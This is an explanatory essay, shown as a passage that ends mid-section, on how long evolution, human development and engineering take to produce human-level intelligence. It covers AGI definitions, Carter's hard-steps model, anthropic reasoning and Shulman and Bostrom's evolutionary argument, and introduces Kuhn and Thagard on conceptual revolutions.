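# How long it takes to produce human-level intelligence, and whether human-level AI would change humanity's worldview

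## The two questions and the terms they use

Human-level intelligence is the ability to match a typical competent adult across nearly all cognitive tasks. Evolution took billions of years to produce a species with this ability, and each person takes about two decades of growth and learning to develop it. Engineers have been trying to build machines with the same ability since about 1950.

The first question is how long it takes to produce intelligence of this kind, and whether the two biological cases help predict how long engineers will need. The second is what would happen to people's worldview, their general picture of what exists and their place in it, if a machine had such intelligence. People might have to rebuild their concepts of mind and of themselves, or the machine might fit existing scientific and philosophical concepts. The questions are linked because how intelligence came about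 bears on how special it is and on whether those who build it must understand it first.

### What "human level" means

A machine with this breadth of ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions differ. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system does a given task) from breadth (how many tasks it can do). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is somewhat higher than a typical adult's level.

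Hendrycks and colleagues also turned their definition into a test. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by finding which test scores rise and fall together. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each ten points, and graded two language models from OpenAI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Newer models have overtaken both, and people still dispute whether any system is at human level, but the totals matter less here than how much the scores varied between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, four points out of ten for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

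Researchers call such a profile "jagged". Training data partly explains it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models are strong in abilities that draw directly on vast amounts of data, and weak in more basic functions such as memory. A model that cannot keep learning after its training has to take in the context of a job afresh each time. Users compensate by giving it long documents at the start of a session, which works for a task that takes an afternoon but much less well for one that lasts weeks.

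Another part is recovering from mistakes. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and never notices a slip. It finishes a hundred-step job without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A person who slips on 5% of steps but catches nine out of ten slips has an effective error rate of 0.5% and finishes about 61% of the time, despite making more initial mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this human advantage largely to metacognition, the monitoring and correcting of one's own performance, and presumes that its absence is one cause of jaggedness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also noted that simple errors could derail AI systems during multi-step projects.

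So "level" is a simplification, because researchers find that a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score can mislead for this reason. A system could score 90 overall with a zero for memory storage, and so have something like amnesia. If human level means nearly all tasks, a machine will reach it only when its weakest abilities are good enough, years after its strongest ones attract public attention.

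The human side of the comparison is also a range. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, observed that chess programs took about four decades to cross the human range in chess, from the level of a beginner to that of the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

A more basic objection is that people are a poor model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that it would be better to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This may well be right about the word "general", but it is a weaker objection to "human-level", which uses people only as a standard of comparison and doesn't depend on how many of all possible tasks they can do.

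### Four processes with four clocks

Evolution is the change of inherited traits in populations through mutation and selection, and it produces a genome that can build a brain. Bodily development is the growth of a fertilised egg into a grown body, including its brain. Individual learning changes that brain through experience. Engineering is the design of machines and programs by people. Its duration can mean the age of the research field, which is more than seventy years, or the time it takes to make a single model, which is months.

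A child needs only two decades because billions of years of evolution came first, so the two times add together. It is less clear how to count the time for a new AI model, which starts with a design that people worked out over decades and then learns from text that billions of people wrote. One of the main disputes is whether making such a model resembles an evolutionary history, a single childhood or neither.

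Development and learning are hard to separate because they happen in the same years, but they do not finish together. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 10,766 Americans aged 8 to 35, who between them had done seventeen tests of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, hold things in mind and suppress impulses. Performance rose fast between 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. *Temporal Course of Interference Control from Early to Late Young Adulthood* cites studies that found the brain matures until around 28. Executive function is only a part of competence, and people go on acquiring knowledge long after 20.

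### Years, operations and data

How long it takes to produce human-level intelligence can be measured in years, though years are often misleading. The second unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step in a computer, such as a multiplication. FLOP counts total operations and FLOP/s counts operations per second, so the total is the rate multiplied by the time. The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

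A hypothetical machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, does 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A warehouse of chips that together perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a hundred days, or 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds, does 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The warehouse runs for about a seventieth of the time but does nearly 1,400 times as much computation, so running time alone doesn't show which did more.

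The third unit is data, meaning how much the learner takes in, whether as words, images or the results of its own actions. The amount of data can vary independently of years and operations. For example, engineers can use more operations without adding data by running the same text through a model several times, or through a larger model. A learner might therefore need few years but many operations, or little data but many years.

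Comparing brains with machines in these units requires four more terms. A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals quickly to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing chemicals that cross a tiny gap and bind to receptors on the other side. A model parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside an AI model that determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that fits those numbers to data or rewards.

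Learning changes the strength of synapses and the value of parameters, but the two are not equivalent. Estimates of the brain's computation rely on some conversion between biological and artificial parts, and that conversion is weak. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that a neuron is a specialised cell that evolution assembled from older regulatory parts, not a simple computing point. The number of operations needed to match one signal between neurons therefore depends on how much of that cellular machinery matters for thinking.

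### The dates

Rocks and genes give different ages for life on Earth. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution of the biosphere*, finds tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimate that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They used the differences that build up between genes over time as a clock, calibrated with fossils and isotope records. Such clocks can be badly wrong. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* recounts that one set of 381 genes gave an age of 3.6 to 4.2 billion years for this ancestor, while the genes for the cell's protein-making machinery alone gave about 7 billion, which is older than the planet.

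*Five Breakthroughs* reports a prevailing view that nervous systems first appeared around 600 million years ago, as a diffuse net of neurons with no brain. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* says they probably appeared in the late Ediacaran, the period that ended about 539 million years ago.

Estimates of when the human and chimpanzee lines split also come from genes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. But turning genetic differences into years requires an assumption about how old parents are when they have offspring. *Generation Length* cites an estimate of 7 to 8 million years ago, which is based on measured parental ages and agrees better with the fossils.

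The earliest known fossils of the *Homo sapiens* lineage come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*. The oldest from eastern Africa is Omo I, from Ethiopia. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* gives it a minimum age of 233,000 years, plus or minus 22,000.

| Event | Date | Source |
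|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Earth | about 4.5 billion years ago | Westall, for the start of the first geological eon |
| First life, from rocks | 3.8–3.7 billion years ago (tenuous); from 3.5 billion (abundant) | Westall |
| Last common ancestor of all life, from genes | 4.33–4.09 billion years ago | Moody and colleagues |
| First nervous systems | about 600 million years ago, or somewhat later | *Five Breakthroughs*; *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* |
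| Human–chimpanzee split | 5.5–6.3 million years ago; 7–8 million on another estimate | *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*; *Generation Length* |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla* |
| Adult competence in one person (executive functions) | 18–20 years of age | Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues |

### What counts as a conceptual revolution

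A conceptual revolution replaces or reclassifies basic concepts rather than only adding facts or tools. The idea owes most to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a science grows steadily for long periods and then goes through a revolution that revises what came before. During the steady periods, scientists share a paradigm, a framework of theory and model solutions that defines a good problem, and a revolution displaces it. Kuhn also called theories from before and after a revolution "incommensurable", meaning that they resist full comparison because they lack a common measure. This was controversial because, as PhilPapers' *Thomas Kuhn* explains, it seemed to leave scientists with no rational basis for choosing the new theory. He later emphasised classification,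 and Wikipedia's *Thomas Kuhn* gives his mature criterion for a revolution as a change in the taxonomic structure of a science's language.

The philosopher Paul Thagard made that criterion much more exact in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992). He pictured a science's concepts as a network, in which links record that one thing is a kind of another (a canary is a kind of bird), or a part of another, or an instance of a concept, or that some rule connects them. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, set out his degrees of change from the mildest to the most severe:

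1. adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale")
2. adding a rule ("whales eat sardines")
3. adding a part ("whales have spleens")
4. adding a kind ("a dolphin is a kind of whale")
5. adding a whole new concept, such as "sound wave"
6. collapsing a distinction between kinds
7. moving a concept to a different branch of the tree, as Darwin did when he put humans among the animals
8. changing the principle that organises the tree, as he did when he replaced a classification by form with one by descent

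Thagard held that the first two are ordinary changes of belief and that the rest go deeper because they alter the hierarchy itself. Revolutions involve major changes in which things are classed as kinds of other things and which are classed as parts of them.

Thagard also answered the worry about rationality. His later chapter *Conceptual Change in Cognitive Science* (2011) holds that a conceptual change is justified when the new theory has greater explanatory coherence than the old one, which roughly means that it makes better joint sense of the evidence. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier explained it as combination with oxygen, and chemists abandoned phlogiston. A less drastic case, closer to the present subject, is the rise of cognitive psychology in the 1950s and 1960s. Psychologists reclassified mental states as information-processing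 states but kept stimulus-response explanations for some simple behaviour.

Thagard's scale makes the question about AI fairly precise. If a human-level machine is one more instance of a thing that thinks, the change is the mildest on the list. If "mind" or "person" has to move to another branch, or the tree needs a new organising principle, the change is among the most severe. The answer may depend on whose tree it is, since a cognitive scientist who regards thinking as information processing already has a branch for the machine, while someone who believes that only an immaterial soul can think does not. Thagard's condition about theories also matters, because a machine is not a theory, and someone could build a working one without any better explanation of what a mind is.

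Social upheaval, loss of status and surprise are all easy to mistake for a conceptual revolution. Tractors and harvesters moved millions of people off the land and remade the countries where this happened, but "food", "labour" and "machine" meant much the same afterwards. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, humans lost first place at chess, which many had considered a summit of intellect, but nobody had to revise their concept of chess or of a computer. In 1938 a trawler off South Africa caught a coelacanth, a fish that zoologists knew only from fossils and thought had been extinct for some 66 million years. The discovery astonished them, but the fish fit their existing classification.

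## How long evolution took, and whether that was typical

Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species with human-level intelligence. This figure is not a reliable estimate of how long evolution usually takes to do so, because it comes from a single planet that was not chosen at random. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers who can ask how it evolved, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect.

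*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, evolving intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation in either scenario would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours gives no reason to prefer one scenario to the other.

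Most traits don't have this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably find themselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard. The presence of intelligence on Earth doesn't provide the same evidence, because no one could find themselves on a planet without it.

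In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrated the mistake with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse, which seems to show that mice are taking the wheat. But if the trap is too small to hold a rat, it would have caught a mouse in either case, so the catch is no evidence about which animal is responsible.

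### Carter's argument from three times

Carter thought we could learn more from when humans evolved than from the fact that they did. He compared three lengths of time. The time taken is how long evolution needed on Earth, about 4 billion years. The time available is how long the planet can support life, which he put at 10 billion years, the length of time the Sun burns hydrogen steadily. The expected time, which nobody knows how to calculate, is how long evolution would need on average to produce a scientific civilisation if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely.

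Carter found it odd that the time evolution took to produce human-level intelligence is within a factor of about two or three of the time available, which is limited by the Sun's lifetime. The Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear burning, while the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things. These processes are unrelated, so their timescales could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million.

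He then considered whether the expected time was about the same as the time available, much shorter, or much longer. He thought the first was implausible without further evidence, because it would require a coincidence between unrelated quantities. If the expected time were much shorter, civilisation should have appeared when the Earth was young. That leaves the possibility that it is much longer, in which case nearly all habitable planets would run out of time. The few that succeeded would have to do so before their star's deadline, but would be unlikely to do so very early, since that would take even more luck. Their inhabitants should expect to find that evolution had used up a good part of the time available, as people find on Earth.

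Carter concluded that the expected time for intelligence to evolve is far longer than the time a planet stays habitable, and that civilisations are therefore exceedingly rare. If he was right, intelligence would usually take far longer to evolve than the four billion years it took on Earth. If planets stay habitable for several billion years, the few where intelligence evolves in time will take roughly four billion years, however long it would take without that limit.

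Carter acknowledged that the argument is only probabilistic. One weakness is that he dismissed a short expected time because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Most of the recent criticism is about that claim.

### The hard-steps model

Carter also noticed that natural selection can work fast. By his estimate, a mutation with an advantage of about 1% can spread through a population in a few thousand generations, which for humans is less than 100,000 years. If selection had pushed steadily towards intelligence, evolution could have produced it tens of thousands of times faster. He supposed that most of the four billion years was spent waiting for a few improbable transitions, called hard steps. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which the planet can support life.

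Suppose an evolutionary step has a constant chance λ of happening in any year. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If the step is hard, meaning that its expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than t, this chance is close to λt, so doubling the time nearly doubles the chance. If evolution needs n such steps and they are independent, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about (λt)ⁿ, which grows in proportion to tⁿ. If the steps differ in difficulty or must happen in a fixed order, only the constant multiplying tⁿ changes.

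Now consider only the planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T. The share of them that had already finished by some earlier time t is

(λt)ⁿ / (λT)ⁿ = (t/T)ⁿ

and λ has cancelled out. Among successful planets, the finishing time depends on how many hard steps there were and hardly at all on how hard they were. The average finishing time is

∫₀ᵀ t · (n tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ) dt = nT/(n+1)

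which leaves T/(n+1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Carter's figure of ten billion years now looks too long, because the Sun is brightening and will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it runs out of hydrogen. Shulman and Bostrom use a total of 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.5/(n+1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 4. Watson's (2008) best guess was also about four. Carter first estimated one or two, because on his figures more than half the time was left. He later raised his estimate, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) indicates.

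The figure of four is less precise than it looks. Intelligence arrived after about 4.4 of the 5.5 billion years, or 0.8 of the period, and under the model, the chance of it arriving that early or earlier with n hard steps is 0.8ⁿ. The economist Robin Hanson worked this out for seven steps. In that case, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so at least as early as Earth did, so Earth's timing would not be rare.

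| Hard steps (n) | Average time left, billions of years | Chance of finishing by 4.4 billion years | Probability of finishing at about 4.4 billion years, relative to n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3 |

The last column shows that an arrival at about 4.4 billion years is only twice as likely with four hard steps as with one, and barely more likely than with seven. The date is good evidence against dozens of hard steps, but it does little to narrow down the number between one and about eight.

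Even this surprised Carter, who had assumed that the number was very large because the fossil record seems to show a steady climb, with an important innovation such as the placenta every hundred million years or so. He saw two ways to explain the mismatch. The Earth might have been about to become uninhabitable for some unforeseen reason, which would leave less time remaining and allow more steps. Or most of the apparent milestones might have been unnecessary, because other routes would also have led to civilisation. He preferred the second explanation, and remarked that there was no obvious reason why civilisation could not have arisen in egg-laying animals.

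The model also treats each step as permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out the only species that had taken it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include such disasters. If they are common, the planets where intelligence evolves will mostly be those that got through the vulnerable stages quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Carter's method would then underestimate the number of steps, though they think the error is modest at plausible rates of disaster.

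### Why hard steps all look alike

The cancellation of λ is hard to believe, even if one accepts the math. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) illustrates it with an example. A person has to open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If the person had unlimited time, the time each lock actually took would make it fairly obvious which lock was which.

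Now suppose that many people try, each with one hour to open all five locks, and that only the successes are reported. A typical success might have times of 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still took much less time than the rest. The other three took about the same time as each other, although one was a hundred times harder than another, because anyone who spent longer on them ran out of time. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would also take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

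The same holds for planets. Suppose four independent steps each have an expected wait of a hundred times the habitable period. About one planet in a hundred million completes them all. If each expected wait is instead a million times the habitable period, about one planet in 10²⁴ does. Successful planets have the same average history in both cases, with intelligence arriving four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. An observer who could see only a successful planet therefore couldn't tell which case applied.

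Hanson's main interest was the origin of life. Life may be hard to start even though it appeared early on Earth, which people often take as a sign that it starts easily. The first of several hard steps has to come early to leave time for the rest. If there are four hard steps and 5.5 billion years to complete them, the first happens within 0.8 billion years on nearly half of the planets that complete all four. The oldest tenuous signs of life in Earth's rocks date from roughly that point in Earth's history.

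### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the existence of observers is no evidence of how easily they arise. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

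The self-sampling assumption (SSA) holds that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was 1%. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1 and raises its probability to 100/101, or about 99%.

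Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

These rules lead to very different views about evolution. If the reference class for SSA is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so their existence favours neither hypothesis and they need other evidence, such as dates. On SIA, easy evolution has an enormous advantage because it produces so many more observers. Someone who initially gave equal weight to Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios would come to favour the easy one by a factor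 of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and evidence for the hard one of a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

However, SIA does not favour the fastest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually arose within a few hundred million years, there would be many observers but few on planets as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom note that this seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence arising fairly reliably but typically taking several billion years. Earth's history would then be close to typical. But they add that SIA also raises the probability that people are living in a computer simulation, which complicates the picture. They conclude only that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not vastly rarer.

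SIA is difficult to accept as the deciding consideration because it yields a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like themselves must, on SIA, become certain of it. SIA's defenders accept such consequences, and SSA is awkward too, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Shulman and Bostrom don't settle the matter, but they find that SIA strongly supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and that SSA offers a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support.

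### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the most useful evidence comes from animals outside the human line. An observation selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. If a mental ability evolved separately in several lineages (convergent evolution), it was probably not very hard to evolve, at least from the point where those lineages split.

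The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

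So complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times from a very simple start. That counts against any hypothesis that the hard part of evolving human-level intelligence was getting from the first nervous systems to brains like a crow's.

This evidence is limited for two reasons. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never be extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards other abilities. The lineages also share everything their common ancestor already had. For example, eyes evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor passed down. Neurons might have been inherited in the same way. If the common ancestor had by extraordinary luck acquired a nervous system that scales up well, all its clever descendants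 would benefit, and comparing them would not reveal that luck.

The evidence also doesn't rule out a hard step between crows and people, since no second species has reached human-level intelligence. But the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, so we would expect to see no rivals even if going from crow-level to human-level intelligence were easy.

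Shulman's slides reduce this to three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the ancestral brain may have been a lucky design. The timing helps a little in assessing the second, because it makes two hard steps in the human line very unlikely, though one is still quite possible. If there were four hard steps in all and the last ended with humans, the chance that another also fell within the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is about 0.4%.

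### Which transitions were hard

The total time gives a rough count of hard steps, and the dates of individual transitions might add information. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step must have happened only once in the history of life, depend on many genes, and be necessary for an intelligent species to evolve. Something that evolved dozens of times, as eyes did, can't have been very improbable. Later authors added that the steps should be spread fairly evenly through time. In a sequence of n hard steps, the average date of step m is mT/(n+1), so the expected gaps are all equal.

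The candidates mentioned most often are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of plants, animals and fungi), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of a series of such transitions in a simplified Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possible value (a prior) and revises it using data. They chose priors meant to assume as little as possible about how long each transition should take, and found that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* explains the approach by imagining a scientist who gives crows puzzles without knowing how hard each one is, and estimates the difficulty from how quickly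 the crows solve them.

The result supports Carter, but it has the same weakness as his reasoning. The dates can rule out very short expected times, but they can't distinguish a wait of ten billion years from one of ten trillion, for the same reason that no one can tell the hard locks apart. The probability that the result gives to very long times therefore depends a good deal on how much the prior gave them. It is safer to conclude that the expected time is probably longer than the Earth's lifetime than that it is many orders of magnitude longer.

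### The case that there were no hard steps

Physicists, economists and futurists did most of the early work on the model. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) instead draw on Earth's history to argue that there may have been no hard steps, and that the environment determined the timing of evolution.

Mills and colleagues first question the claim that each candidate step happened only once. A transition could have happened several times, especially billions of years ago, and left surviving descendants from only one occasion. The capture of a photosynthetic bacterium by a complex cell, which gave plants their chloroplasts, looked unique until biologists found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known. Mills and colleagues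 doubt that anyone would recognise these species from fossils if they had lived and died out a billion years ago.

A transition might also have happened only once because the first lineage to make it prevented others from doing so. Early oxygen-producing microbes may have taken over the available habitat before any competitor could perfect the same chemistry. The first living things may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later. Once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life probably could not have started again. Mills and colleagues suggest that several species related to ours may have been on the way to human-level intelligence before *Homo sapiens* displaced them.

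They answer Carter's remark about delay directly, by explaining why everything took so long. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no free oxygen. Oxygen rose above trace levels between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest human settlements, people can't live permanently where oxygen is below about 53 to 59% of today's level. Open fires need nearly 88%. By this measure, the planet has been reliably fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history, and the four billion years were mostly the time oxygen took to build up. The 2024 preprint of the paper described humans as having evolved "on time", neither early nor late.

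If they are right, Earth's timing could be fairly typical of planets like it. Most of the wait would have been for oxygen to build up, which has little to do with how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Once conditions allowed it, intelligence might have evolved comparatively quickly.

The case is stronger for some transitions than for others. The need for oxygen clearly explains why there were no large animals three billion years ago. It explains much less about the last 400 million years, when the air was suitable and a great many land animals lived without ever making fire. It's also unclear how much oxygen the first animals needed, so Mills and colleagues can't show that animals appeared as soon as the air allowed. They claim to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

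### Hanson's reply and Watson's compromise

Hanson answered the preprint in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, and added a note when the final version came out in February 2025. He distinguishes four ways a transition can delay evolution. Some condition may have to change first, or a process may take a fixed time. Evolution may have to search at random until it finds a rare solution, which is called a hard step. Or a system may settle permanently into one of several states, with only one chance to reach the right one.

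He grants that any single transition on the list might have had to wait for a suitable environment, but he objects that Mills and colleagues leave the overall pattern unexplained. The big transitions are spaced roughly equally, and the gaps are about as long as the time that remains before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. One would expect this pattern if there were hard steps, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if there were none. He also argues that without hard steps civilisations should be common, so something else would have to explain why no one has seen one spread across the galaxy.

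In the first point, the time remaining is stronger evidence than the even spacing, which is weaker than it appears. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between the five main candidates at 0.84 billion years, with the longest gap two to three times the shortest. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. In any one history, random gaps should vary a lot, and the longest of four would be at most three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The observed gaps are therefore more regular than hard steps would usually produce. Researchers also use even spacing as a test when they choose candidates, so some of the regularity comes from that selection. The absence of visible civilisations elsewhere is evidence against intelligence evolving easily only if civilisations tend to spread and to be visible, and Mills and colleagues note that searches so far have covered very little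 of the space they would need to.

The Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson takes a position between the two in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025). He keeps the hard steps but accepts that the planet needed time to change after each one. Photosynthetic microbes were releasing oxygen roughly half a billion years before it built up in the air, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotic cells and the changes that led to large animals.

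If such delays make the next step impossible for a total of Δ years, chance can produce a step only in the other T − Δ years, and the average time left over becomes (T − Δ)/(n+1). Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and has humans arriving four-fifths of the way through, which leaves 1.14 billion years. This gives n = 4 without delays and about 2.7, so two or three hard steps, with delays of 1.5 billion years. His candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and the emergence of humans. He includes humans because no other technological species appeared in the last 500 million years, though he sees no fundamental reason why one could not have.

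This seems the most reasonable position at present. The environmental delays are real, and the long wait after the air became breathable is hard to explain by a lack of oxygen. But Watson grants that the alternative is also defensible. The number of steps also depends heavily on how long the delays lasted, which no one knows well.

The two views lead to different predictions about other planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers will find almost no planets with air like modern Earth's, even if simple microbes are common. If there were no hard steps, most planets where life starts should develop such air, given enough time. Watson suggests that astronomers look for oxygen together with methane, because oxygen alone can form without life. The two gases destroy each other, so if both are present, something must keep replacing them. A single clear detection would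 be the first evidence on this question from a planet where observers did not have to evolve.

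## How much computation evolution used, and what follows for AI

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do the same within this century. Moravec made a comparison with flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

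Chalmers's version of the argument, as Shulman and Bostrom set it out, starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. Its second premise is that if evolution could do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The premise about evolution is the standard scientific account of human origins, though someone who thinks that minds require an immaterial soul will reject it. If it is true, a physical process can produce intelligence, so making it is possible in principle. The premise about engineers is much more doubtful, because evolution's success doesn't show that people can do the same, or do it soon. The comparison with flight doesn't settle the matter, because engineers have flown since 1903 but have not yet built a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself as a housefly does.

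### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of getting from evolution to engineers. The argument from problem difficulty treats our evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard to evolve.
3. If it is not hard to evolve, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce.
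4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably produce it before long.

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many variants of a design, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through.

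Both arguments fail if human intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck. The abilities of octopuses and crows make it less likely that such luck was needed after the first nervous systems appeared, but they don't rule it out.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that anyone who defends premise 3 by pointing out that AI researchers are clever and keep finding new methods needs separate evidence for that optimism, which the history of life can't supply. Someone with enough confidence in researchers also doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect researchers to solve even problems that defeat blind search. The argument therefore matters most to people who think researchers are at least as good as blind search, but not so good that the difficulty of the problem hardly matters. That is a reasonable position, and probably a common one.

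Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4, but it is vague. A problem that takes ten years and one that takes two hundred could both count as "not extremely difficult". The claim about computers is easier to check because it concerns a quantity.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

AI engineers can skip much of what evolution did. Evolving the chemistry that powers cells may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history, but computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent that chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only animals with nervous systems. They note Eric Baum's objection that some earlier developments matter too, because the way genomes are organised may help evolution find good designs.

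They count neurons rather than animals because testing the variants usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and a fair test of a brain design plausibly requires running the brain while it develops, learns and acts.

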